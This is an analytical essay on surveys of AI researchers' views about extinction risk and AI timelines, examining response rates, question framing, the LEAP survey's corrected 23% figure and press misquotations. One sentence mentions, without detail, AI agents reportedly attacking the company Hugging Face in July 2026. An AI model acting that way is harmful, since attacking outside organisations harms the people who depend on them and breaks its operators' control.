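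Differences between demographic groups probably matter less. Women were underrepresented and expected fewer extreme outcomes, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. People with a first degree from Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe. Grace says that they were also less likely to respond, and that an unbiased survey would therefore sound more alarming. This is plausible, but the journal report gives the low response rate for people "in Asia" and the higher median for people who studied there, and the two groups may not fully overlap.

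### Response rate, size and funding

Grace also answers "No" when asked whether the response rate was low. Her main source is Hamilton's 2003 white paper on online surveys. The ESPAI's 15% is well below the median of 26% that Hamilton found across 199 surveys, but above the rate of about 10% that his analysis suggests for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. AI Impacts had collected 20,066 addresses for the ESPAI. Grace also cites a 2025 survey from University College London with a response rate of 4%.

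A reader had already rejected this kind of defence in January 2024, in the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, the reader argued, and would probably have given different answers. That other expert surveys also get few responses does nothing to fix this. The objection is right, and a standard formula shows why. The error in a survey's average is

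(1 − r) × (R − N)

where r is the response rate, R the average answer among respondents and N the average the others would have given. At a 15% response rate, 85% of any difference between the two groups ends up in the published average. At 26% it would be 74%, and at 4% it would be 96%. The response rate matters less than either side of the argument suggests. What matters most is the difference between R and N, which nobody has measured.

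Grace is right that 2,778 respondents is a large number for a survey of AI researchers, but size does nothing about non-response bias.

She says the team has little incentive to please its funders, because money for this sort of work has been easy to find and much of what the team raises for the survey goes to respondents. She thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it to please a funder, though she admits that a team that only wanted to look unbiased might also spend the money this way.

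This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the team deliberately biased its results. A more plausible worry is that funders who care about AI risk support people who want to ask about it, and the ease of raising money is as consistent with that worry as with Grace's reply. She also leaves out some of her better evidence. In the journal report, Grace and colleagues name the funders as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, and the questions and anonymised answers are public, so anyone can redo the analysis.

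The FAQ's last question is whether this is "low quality research" that couldn't get into a journal. It isn't, since the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 survey and, just before the FAQ came out, the 2023 one. However, peer review is only a limited guarantee of quality, as the impossible table shows.

### Whether "5%" means 5%

Even with a perfect sample, the probabilities respondents write down might not match what they believe. People have little practice with small probabilities, so someone who types "5%" may have in mind a chance that a careful forecaster would put at one in a million.

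The main evidence for this is an experiment by Karger and colleagues in their 2023 report for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

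The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change affected the answers. It also can't show which answers are closer to what people believe, because a percentage scale may raise answers and a list of very unlikely events may lower them.

In the FAQ, Grace argues that respondents overstating very small probabilities is unlikely to be a big problem for her survey. She says a respondent whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5%. A Rethink Priorities poll of the American public fits this. The most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was around 1%, but the median was around 15%, so the median answer did not come from people who wanted to give a very low number.

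But the graduates in Karger's experiment gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause before anyone showed them the long odds, and nobody rounds 1 in 15 million up to 5%. A likelier explanation is that people use small percentages almost as words, with 5% meaning something like "unlikely, but take it seriously". Grace's argument rules out rounding as the problem, but not this looser use of numbers.

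She also argues that even if 5% means less than 1%, that doesn't explain the many answers of 10% and 50%. It would be strange if they were all confused attempts to write a tiny number. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only the 5% answers are unreliable, but it is weaker if people use the whole scale loosely, because then all the answers could be too high.

Her point about replication is more persuasive. As far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once, in an extreme and surprising form. Even if others confirmed it, they would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were better. That is a fair reason not to replace 5% with one in several million, though the 5% remains uncertain.

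Grace adds that if thinking in terms of unlikely events lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about the subject should give lower numbers. In 2023 they gave higher ones. But as she said in 2024, people may think about the subject because they are worried. Those who quickly decided the risk was negligible may have stopped thinking about it.

A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that question format probably affected the experts in the institute's own forecasting tournament less than the public, because most of them already had considered views. This is less reassuring for the ESPAI, because Grace relies on respondents who had barely thought about the subject to show that enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. Those respondents are the most likely to give a different number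 if the format changes, so it is hard to use their answers both as proof that the sample is sound and as considered estimates of the risk.

Grace and colleagues are more cautious in the journal report. They say a similar effect "might apply" to their participants, though expertise and quantitative training may reduce it. The 2023 survey did not test this directly. A test would take little extra work, since the software already shows different wordings to random groups and could show one group a "1 in X" version.

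### The limitations Grace concedes

Near the end of the FAQ, Grace lists what she sees as the survey's main weaknesses. The first is that researchers' predictions are unreliable, as the framing effects suggest. Respondents also disagree so widely that most must be quite far from the truth, although their average could still be useful. Elsewhere she advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates and to respond with more careful analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

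She nevertheless defends asking for guesses, much as she had on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, and adds that the usual alternative is relying on the unstated guesses of a few policymakers. She also says the survey disproves the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. That is about the safest conclusion to draw from the survey, because more than 1,500 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and this is true whatever the people who didn't respond think.

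Grace's second limitation, which matters most for how people quote the survey, is that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. The team included disempowerment in the question because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. Written comments suggest the fraction for extinction is low, and she adds that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues. She warns that simplifying the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead readers, especially if the word "extinction" makes them think of different causes.

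This differs from her guess in March 2023 that much of the probability on extremely bad outcomes was for "human extinction levels of disaster". In the journal report, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of that probability was for extinction or similar disempowerment. If they are right and little of it was for literal extinction, respondents mostly had disempowerment in mind. There is little evidence on either point, but a headline about AI wiping out humanity may describe only a small part of what researchers meant.

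The remaining limitation is non-response bias. Grace says the team could do more to measure it, for instance by paying some people much more than $50. If a random group were offered the larger payment and more of them responded, the results would include people who normally don't respond. A lower median in that group would suggest that worried researchers are overrepresented in the ordinary sample.

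The team ran part of such an experiment in 2023, when it offered $50 to 5% of its addresses and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, although Grace's impression earlier that year was that payment had made little difference. The team then extended the offer to everyone. Grace and colleagues don't report whether the two groups gave different answers. With about 1,000 people in each group, that comparison would have been noisy but more direct evidence than anything in the FAQ.

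Grace introduces the list by saying that these weaknesses do not affect the results about expert concern over "extinction or similar". That claim is too strong, because non-response bias could affect those results more than any others in the survey.

### Which misreadings the FAQ corrects

Ten of the FAQ's twelve answers are for readers who might trust the survey too little. Another lists the survey's limitations, and the answer about guesses does some of both. The balance looks different among the errors people had made in public.

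| Error | Effect on readers | Treatment in the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Small question counts mean people skipped the question | they dismiss the survey | two full answers |
| Worried researchers produced the result by responding more | they dismiss the survey | the longest answer |
| About 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe | too reassuring | none |
| Respondents saw "a 5% chance", without "at least" | too reassuring | none |
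| "Extinction" stands for extinction or disempowerment | too alarming | two paragraphs under limitations |
| The control variant's 10% applies to AI risk in general | too alarming | a mention that one question got 10% |
| Respondents stand for all AI researchers | can be too alarming | an argument that the bias is small |
| 2047 is the experts' date for human-level AI | hides the much later date for jobs | a general remark about inconsistent answers |

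In the FAQ, Grace gives much less attention to overstatements of the survey's results than to doubts about the survey. She spends two paragraphs on the shortening of "extinction or disempowerment" and doesn't address the claim that half of *all* AI researchers see a 10% risk. She also doesn't suggest a safer wording, although AI Impacts had used a good one, "human extinction or similar", in January 2024.

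However, Grace also leaves out the most common press errors of January 2024, which made the results sound too reassuring, so the FAQ's omissions don't all favour alarm. Because she wrote the FAQ to defend the survey's methods, it offers little help to a journalist who already trusts the survey and wants to quote it correctly.

That focus is understandable in a post about methodology, but Grace also hoped to stop misconceptions from "muddying interpretation" of the next results. Misquotation confuses interpretation at least as much as doubts about the response rate do. Her passage on dropouts could also mislead readers, because it calls the questions about extremely bad outcomes and disempowerment "the extinction questions".

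## Corrections and counter-claims by other survey teams

On 10 November 2025, ten days after Grace published the FAQ, the Forecasting Research Institute released the first report of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute, which had also run the "1 in X" experiment, recruited 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations and sends them questions about AI every month. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. About three weeks after the release, the institute changed its description of one of the best-known results.

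### A forecast of votes

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer.

Panelists were actually asked to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each of three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid) at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The 23% is therefore the average forecast of one scenario's share of that future vote.

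A forecast of a vote can be a long way from a probability. Here are two invented experts who both answer 23%.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Own probability of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | 86% | 50% |
| Share that will choose "rapid" if it is not | 16% | 5% |
| Average share expected | 23% | 23% |

If p is the expert's own probability, and a and b are the two shares in the middle rows, the last row is

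p × a + (1 − p) × b

which gives 8.6 + 14.4 for Expert A and 20 + 3 for Expert B. Expert B thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as Expert A does, but expects the panel to be split over whether it has happened. The answer is sure to match p only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and to be right.

Even this assumes that people answer with the average of the votes they can imagine. That is the best strategy when forecasts are scored by squared error, as LEAP's are. If the institute scored absolute error, Expert A's best answer would be 16% and Expert B's would be 5%. It seems unlikely that many panellists worked this out in the middle of a long survey.

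### How the institute came to change the report

Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) originally contained other complaints, and Bouchard added this one on 20 November with the caveat "I may be mistaken". Bouchard compared the result to an election forecast. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, and nobody can work out the chance of winning from the vote share alone.

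In an earlier exchange about a smaller point, one of the report's authors had agreed that the institute's forum post was missing a qualifier and promised to add it. In the post, the institute had announced "a 23% chance of a 'rapid' AI progress scenario" and then listed the novels and the cancer cures, without explaining that 23% was the chance of progress being closer to that scenario than to the other two. Progress could fall well short of curing cancer and still be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one.

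The same author defended calling the answers probabilities, arguing that nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid". The institute therefore uses the panel's later judgement in place of the truth, so that it can score and reward forecasts. That is a good reason to ask how the panel will vote, but it doesn't make a share of votes a probability. Bouchard gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The answer should be close to 0% or 100%, however unsure the respondent is about the eruption.

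Bouchard could not persuade the institute and passed the argument to another forum writer, known as titotal, who succeeded. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal explained that the report contained three versions of the question.

| Question | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | implied by the main text |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | implied by the footnotes |
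| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | the questionnaire |

The second differs from both the first and the third. In titotal's example, a person gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would have a 90% chance of recognising it if it happened and a 20% chance of wrongly announcing it if it didn't. That person should put the chance of the panel choosing "rapid" at about 36%.

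By 2 December, 12 days after Bouchard first doubted the probabilities, the institute had changed the report and the forum post. Both now say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest. Four days later, titotal published the full explanation, after Connacher Murphy and Ezra Karger of the institute had checked it for factual errors.

The new sentence describes the question correctly, but some respondents probably misread the question the same way the report did. According to titotal, a superforecaster named David Mathers admitted to this. If so, the 23% mixes votes and probabilities in unknown proportions. It may be higher or lower than what the experts believed, so I would not use it as evidence of what they believed.

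Karger told titotal that the point was useful but had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. That seems right. The 23% helped to support the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, but so did a forecast of 2% growth in white-collar jobs by 2030, at a time when some of those company heads were predicting mass unemployment. The question was one of 18. It was also the one that came closest to asking how fast AI will improve overall, so people were always likely to quote it alone. (They can also confuse it with another 23% in the same summary, the share of experts who expected AI to master a difficult mathematics test by 2030.)

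titotal wanted the institute to ask experts directly for their own probability, and then to ask separately about the panel, so that it could still score the forecasts. A later question goes part of the way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. That is at least a question about a probability, and the text reports it as one about the panel's agreement. The heading above it drops the panel and says that most experts expect AGI before 2100.

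### The objection to three scenarios

Bouchard's original complaint was about the choice of scenarios, and the institute changed nothing in response. Respondents could divide the panel's votes only among slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI would handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots would load dishwashers in some homes. Bouchard thought calling this "slow" would raise people's expectations, and wanted the lowest option to be one in which AI hardly improves.

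The report's author replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario, and that other questions in the survey cover a wider range of outcomes. Some people had even told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. The reply answers the objection that pessimists had no option to choose, but not the worry about anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards whatever they have just read, because sophisticated respondents may do this too.

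The report's summary strengthens Bouchard's objection. It describes the slow scenario as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels" and says the average expert gave this a 28% chance. But the scenario respondents read included robots that load dishwashers, which is hard to call a plateau.

Bouchard put the chance of reaching the slow scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 at well under one in a thousand, but the software part already looks much closer than that estimate implies. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 the testing organisation METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. That result does not cover the scenario's robots. Only an experiment that gives different scenarios to random groups can show whether the scenarios biased the answers, as AI Impacts does with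 its question variants. The author said that LEAP was including tests of framing and would share more on them later.

### Three per cent and five per cent

The University College London team asked AI researchers a clear question and reported the answers accurately, but the answers only partly support the team's conclusion.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In one open-ended question, the team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Existential risk got 3.4%. They write in the abstract that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks", despite the attention these risks get from the media and policymakers.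 Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" in an essay about the survey.

The 3% figure is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, because the first is the share of researchers who named extinction as their greatest worry and the second is a probability. If 100 researchers all gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment, three could consistently name extinction as their greatest worry while the other 97 named something they can already see, such as fake news, lost jobs or fraud.

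The share of people who name an issue first is a poor guide to how many care about it at all. In the London survey, for example, only 1.1% of the answers were about training data, yet more than 65% of respondents wanted limits on the public text and images that AI companies may use to train their models.

Existential risk, at 3.4%, ranked 16th among the categories, but even the largest, malicious use, had only 10.6%. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) also overlap with the question AI Impacts asks. Combined with existential risk, they could make up as much as 8.4% of answers, near the top of the list, though the total would be lower if the team put some answers in more than one category. Merging categories raises the totals for other worries too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.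 Karanam does warn that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI, but this warning doesn't appear in the paper's abstract.

The survey corrects the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it doesn't refute the ESPAI's 5% figure. Respondents to both surveys ranked false information among their leading concerns.

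A better argument for the London team's side is that hardly anyone named human extinction as their greatest worry, as someone who really believed it had a one-in-twenty chance of happening might be expected to. In 2024, something similar puzzled Grace, who wondered whether her respondents meant what they had written. The London answers add to that doubt, though they come from different people and can't settle it.

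### The quarrel over methods

O'Donovan and colleagues write that the ESPAI's framing undermines the value of its findings, because the survey treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and asks them for the probability of human extinction. In their view, this approach reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty among researchers and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

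Part of this criticism is fair. Grace herself has said that her respondents are unlikely to be forecasting experts, and people can use an open question to raise worries that no survey designer thought of. But the charge about diversity is hard to accept, because AI Impacts has published charts of individual answers since 2017 and its questionnaire also covers misinformation, inequality and other everyday risks.

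Grace had criticised the London survey first, in the FAQ, which appeared after an earlier report of the survey's results. She acknowledged that it was 53% larger than the 2023 ESPAI but called its methodology worse "in most relevant ways". AI Impacts lists a 4% response rate against the ESPAI's 15%, no apparent effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, an unclear choice of population, and the exclusion of 20% of completed surveys.

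The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, not 4%. The team emailed 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. It then analysed the 4,260 (4.3% of those emailed) who had also ticked "yes" on the consent form. Grace's 15% counts everyone who gave the ESPAI at least one answer, so a fairer comparison would use the same stage for both surveys.

| Stage | London survey, 2024 | ESPAI, 2023 |
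|---|---|---|
| Opened or started | 7.6% | about 18% |
| Answered at least one question | not given | 15% |
| Reached the end | 5.3% | 14% |
| Included in the analysis | 4.3% | 15% |

Grace's comparison exaggerates the gap, but AI Impacts' response rates were still more than twice the London survey's at every stage. The ESPAI's percentages are of people with working addresses, while the London survey's are of everyone emailed, which makes the ESPAI's rates look slightly better by comparison. AI Impacts had offered $50, whereas the London team paid nothing and sent two reminders.

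O'Donovan and colleagues defend their rate by pointing to another survey of AI scientists that got 8%. Grace had defended hers in much the same way, but this kind of comparison doesn't help either case.

Some of her other criticisms are stronger than others. The 2026 paper explains where the names came from and says that the team picked the people to email at random, so her complaint about an unclear population is now weak. Her 20% figure is correct, since the team excluded 1,058 of the 5,318 completed surveys. The team attributes this to missing consent but doesn't explain why so many people would finish a survey they hadn't agreed to take. Grace's strongest point is about non-response. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer, but they don't report comparing respondents with non-respondents, as AI Impacts had done.

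The paper replies to Grace only in a footnote, which recommends the FAQ as "an interesting response" on the methods of both surveys but answers none of her points. The footnote also dates the FAQ to 2024, a year too early. Neither team has explained to readers that the 3% and 5% figures are compatible, which would have been more useful than arguing over whose response rate was lower.

### The nuclear war statement

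In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, a branch of AI, whether they agreed or disagreed with a list of statements. In the survey, 36% agreed it is "plausible" that decisions made by an AI or machine-learning system could lead this century to a disaster at least as severe as all-out nuclear war.

This claim is weaker than it sounds because "plausible" has no number attached, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree while someone who puts it at 5% disagrees. The 36% therefore can't be compared with the 38% of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The statement also covers only decisions made by AI systems, not people using AI as a weapon, and a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war need not mean extinction.

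In early coverage from 2022, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter *What You May Have Missed #2* reported that one in three NLP researchers thought AI "could cause a global catastrophe this century". It named the field correctly and kept "could", one of the two hedges in the survey's statement.

The result became less accurate in April 2023, after Stanford University included it in its annual AI Index report.

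| Outlet | Who holds the view | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune | "a third of researchers" | a new Stanford report |
| Futurism | 36% of researchers | Stanford, as the body that ran the survey |
| Fox News | 36% of the language-processing research community | researchers from three universities |

The headline of Bove (2023), *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, doesn't name the field surveyed, so a survey of one branch of AI reads like a survey of all of it. Futurism also leaves the field out of its opening, and it names the wrong surveyor. Fox News gets both right but attributes the respondents' answers to their whole community. All three use the phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which isn't in the survey's statement and probably came from Stanford's report.

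None of these passages includes the word "plausible". The omission matters most in Futurism's version, where researchers "believe" that AI could cause such a disaster, because agreeing that something is plausible is a weaker position than "believe" suggests.

Michael and colleagues do not appear to have corrected this coverage. The closest is a sentence by Samuel Bowman, a co-author of the survey, which Bausch (2023) quoted on his blog that same April. Bowman gives the number of respondents (480), says that the survey targeted a venue for language research, and quotes the statement in full, including "plausible". Everyone should have quoted the result this way. But Bowman was citing the survey while making another argument and did not say that anyone had got it wrong.

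### Who noticed, and where the fixes appeared

| | LEAP | London survey | Language-processing survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the problem lay | the institute's own report and forum post | the conclusion drawn from an accurate figure | other people's summaries |
| Who raised it | two forum writers | Grace, who criticised only the methods | none of the survey's authors, as far as is known |
| Time to a response | 12 days | about five months | no correction found |
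| Where it appeared | in the corrected sentences themselves | in a footnote | nowhere |

LEAP's correction was the fastest and the best placed, partly because the error was easy to prove. The institute had printed the exact question in an appendix, so readers could compare it with the main text. The report had more than twenty authors, including some well-known critics of careless claims about AI, but it was an outsider who made the comparison. Even an error that is easy to prove can still go uncorrected. AI Impacts' "greater than 10%" remained in the journal version of its paper after appearing in the preprint, although its own chart contradicts the figure.

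Correcting the original sentence also let later readers copy the right wording. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarised LEAP on his blog that December and wrote that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. However, ETC Journal's website hosts a copy of the report with the old wording, and the institute can't edit that copy. Michael and colleagues were in a harder position because by 2023 journalists were working from Stanford's summary, so no change to the original paper would have reached them.

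## The survey results published in 2026

Grace wrote the FAQ to prepare readers for the fourth ESPAI, which researchers had answered in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results 21 months later, in September 2026, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio and a Czech technology site. The paper's title, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, summarizes the findings.

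The 2024 survey's results took longer to appear than those of any earlier round. The 2016 results took about a year, the 2022 results a day and the 2023 results about three months. In July 2025, forum user AlexChalk (2025) asked in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* for anything newer than the 2023 figures, and Grace replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts repeated the promise that October in the FAQ on its blog, which was still the newest post there in mid-April 2026.

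Meanwhile, people kept using the 2023 numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard, found that listeners gave an average 50.5% chance of extinction or disempowerment before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. It lists possible reasons for the gap, including the more than two years between the surveys, the self-selected audience and the reworded question. The researchers' mean in December 2024 was 18.3%, so using it would have narrowed the gap by only about two points.

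### Who answered

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used in the previous round. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 responses.

AI Impacts discarded 472 responses, 23% of the total, because they came from people it had invited by mistake. In the FAQ, Grace had criticized the London survey for excluding 20% of its responses. The two exclusions are not equivalent, since removing people who should not have been invited corrects the sample, whereas the London team dropped people it had meant to reach because they had not ticked a consent box. Still, Portfolio does not explain how AI Impacts decided who was outside the intended population, and readers who have seen Grace's criticism will want to know.

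The exclusions also make it easy to miscalculate the response rate. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives 8%, but this repeats the mistake behind Sundin's 4% by removing people from the numerator while leaving others like them in the denominator. If the people invited by mistake were as willing to answer as everyone else, the response rate among genuine authors was also about 10%. If they were less willing, which seems likely for people who don't work in the field, the rate among genuine authors was somewhat higher.

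Either way, the response rate fell by about a third from 15% in 2023. The 2023 rate was high compared with the benchmark of about 10% for large mailing lists that AI Impacts cited in the FAQ, but the new rate is ordinary. The 2023 and 2024 mailing lists were almost the same size, so size can't explain the drop. Grace drew on written comments from the 2024 responses in the FAQ, so she already had those responses when she wrote it, but her answer on response rates uses the 2023 figure.

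The AI Impacts home page wrongly describes the 2024 round as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time". A few lines below, it lists the larger 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The error was still there in late November 2026. The claim was true of the 2023 survey, which Grace describes in nearly the same words in the FAQ, so someone may have carried the phrase over. The error doesn't affect the survey results, but journalists could repeat it.

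### A median that doubled

The median answer to the general variant of the extinction or disempowerment question rose from 5% to 10%. A headline saying that AI researchers' estimate of the risk has doubled would be misleading.

Because answers cluster at 5% and 10%, a small shift in responses can move the median from one to the other. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the general variant gave at least 10%. The median reaches 10% when half do, so three more people in every hundred were enough to double it. The other measures moved much less.

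| Measure | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median, general variant | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general variant | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Mean, three variants combined | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| Share giving at least 10%, three variants combined | 47% | 51% |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2116 | 2098 |
| Want faster progress over the next five years | 38% | 34% |
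| Want slower progress | 35% | 34% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 70% | 72% |

(The combined figures for 2023 are averages of the published results for each variant, weighted by the number of answers. The rest of the 2023 column comes from Grace and colleagues, the 2024 column from Portfolio.)

The share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose by about four points, a little more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. The rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because the response rate fell at the same time. Suppose that 47% of the whole field would have given at least 10% in both years, and that in 2023 these researchers were as willing to answer as the others. If in 2024 they responded at a rate of 11.2% and the others at 9.5%, the overall response rate would be 10.3% and the share among respondents would be 51%. A gap of less than two points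 between the groups' response rates would therefore account for the entire increase.

Researchers may well have become more worried during 2024. The earlier HLMI date and the rise in support for "much slower" progress from 5% to 9% both suggest this. But both results come from the same respondents, so they can't show whether the whole field changed or only the part of it that answers surveys.

Portfolio writes that the horizon for HLMI shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Both figures are right, but the comparison can exaggerate how much the forecast changed, because eight of the 27 years lost are the years that passed in the meantime. The forecast date moved by 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. Portfolio also says that respondents estimated the year in which the probability reaches 50%. Only some of them did so directly, and the published date comes from the averaged curves. For 2022, Portfolio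 gives 2059, which Grace and colleagues had since corrected to 2060.

Portfolio gives the later date for jobs, which most coverage of earlier rounds left out. The gap between the two forecasts is 56 years, down from 69, and according to Portfolio the authors still say they don't know why it is so large.

### Three variants in one number

The 51% in the table combines the three variants of the extinction or disempowerment question. Portfolio reports that it is based on 1,489 answers and that 26% of those respondents gave at least a 25% chance. The Czech site quotes the same count, so presumably AI Impacts, not a journalist, combined the variants.

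This helps prevent two misreadings. Critics can no longer divide a few hundred answers to one variant by everyone invited, because the number of answers shown is 94% of all respondents. And nobody can pick the variant with the highest result, as people did, mostly without noticing, when they claimed in 2023 that half of AI researchers saw a 10% risk of extinction. The larger count also narrows the 95% margin of error, which is about 2.5 points on the 51%, compared with 8 for the control variant in 2022. That supports saying "about half" of respondents but not quite "most", since the true share could be slightly below 50% even among the sort of people who answer.

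The drawback of the single figure is that it answers a combined question AI Impacts never asked anyone. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41% to 51% across the three variants of the question, and a single figure does not show this range. It also leaves no room for the caveat "Depending on how we asked", which the team had added to the journal abstract of the 2023 survey.

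Someone who reads the pooled result as an answer to the general question will be off by very little, since the combined mean is 18.2% and the mean for the general variant alone is 18.3%. The wording about control seems to push answers up, the time limit pulls them down, and the two effects roughly cancel. But readers who see only the pooled result miss the evidence that wording matters, which Grace had spent years trying to get people to notice.

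Comparisons with the previous round are more likely to mislead. The range of 38% to 51% in the abstracts of the 2023 report also covers the question about extremely bad outcomes, which produced the 38%. The new 51% therefore looks like a 13-point rise when compared with the bottom of that range, but no change when compared with the top.

Hanania, who writes a newsletter on politics, summarizes the same answers better in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave 25% or more. The range from 1% to 25% covers the middle half of the answers, which is the range Adamczewski had wanted AI Impacts to show for its dates. Hanania concludes that "the field can't agree on anything".

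That is right about the size of the risk but too strong as a general verdict, since 72% of respondents wanted more safety research. One of his readers suggested, more usefully, that some respondents who gave low answers may expect governments to prevent a catastrophe, in which case their 1% is no argument against regulation. The question didn't specify whether to assume that governments will act, so the answers can't show how many respondents thought this way.

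### Which caveats came from the authors

Portfolio's October 2026 article includes more warnings about the numbers than almost any article on the 2023 survey did, but it attributes only some of them to the survey's authors.

| Caveat in Portfolio's article | Credited to the authors? |
|---|---|
| Researchers at the companies building the most advanced AI are probably underrepresented | yes |
| Even experts may be inaccurate about a risk without precedent | yes |
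| The reason for the gap between the HLMI and jobs dates is unclear | yes |
| The sample does not stand for all AI experts or for the industry | no |
| The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction | no |
| The answers were more than 18 months old when they came out | no |

The first caveat is the newest. The reason given is that the leading companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. The 2023 team found that people in industry were less likely to respond, but this problem is different. Researchers who no longer publish are never invited, so a larger payment or a vaguer email wouldn't help.

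It is hard to say which way their absence pushes the results. The Czech article, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. These twelve people can't represent thousands of engineers, because Palisade Research, the non-profit that conducted the interviews, found them through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are overrepresented.

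Portfolio remarks that the age of the data does not reduce their significance, but that depends on how they are used. Old answers are the right evidence for Portfolio's own argument that the alarm of September 2026 was nothing new and that researchers had held such views for years. These answers can't show what the same researchers think now. Every respondent had finished before OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and before the warnings from insiders that followed.

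### The first articles

Far too few articles about the results have turned up to tell whether the press as a whole has become more careful since January 2024. Both news reports are good. Portfolio explains that the question is about more than extinction and that the answers are guesses, not measured frequencies. It also reports that respondents were evenly divided between faster and slower progress, and that far more were worried about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

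It also does something that neither survey team had done, and explains to readers why the London team's 3% doesn't refute AI Impacts' results.

The line advertising the article is less accurate than the article itself. It says that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or loss of power at 10% or more. This is much more accurate than the famous 2023 claim, which left out loss of power, but it still generalizes from the survey's respondents to AI researchers as a whole, despite the warning in the article's note on methods.

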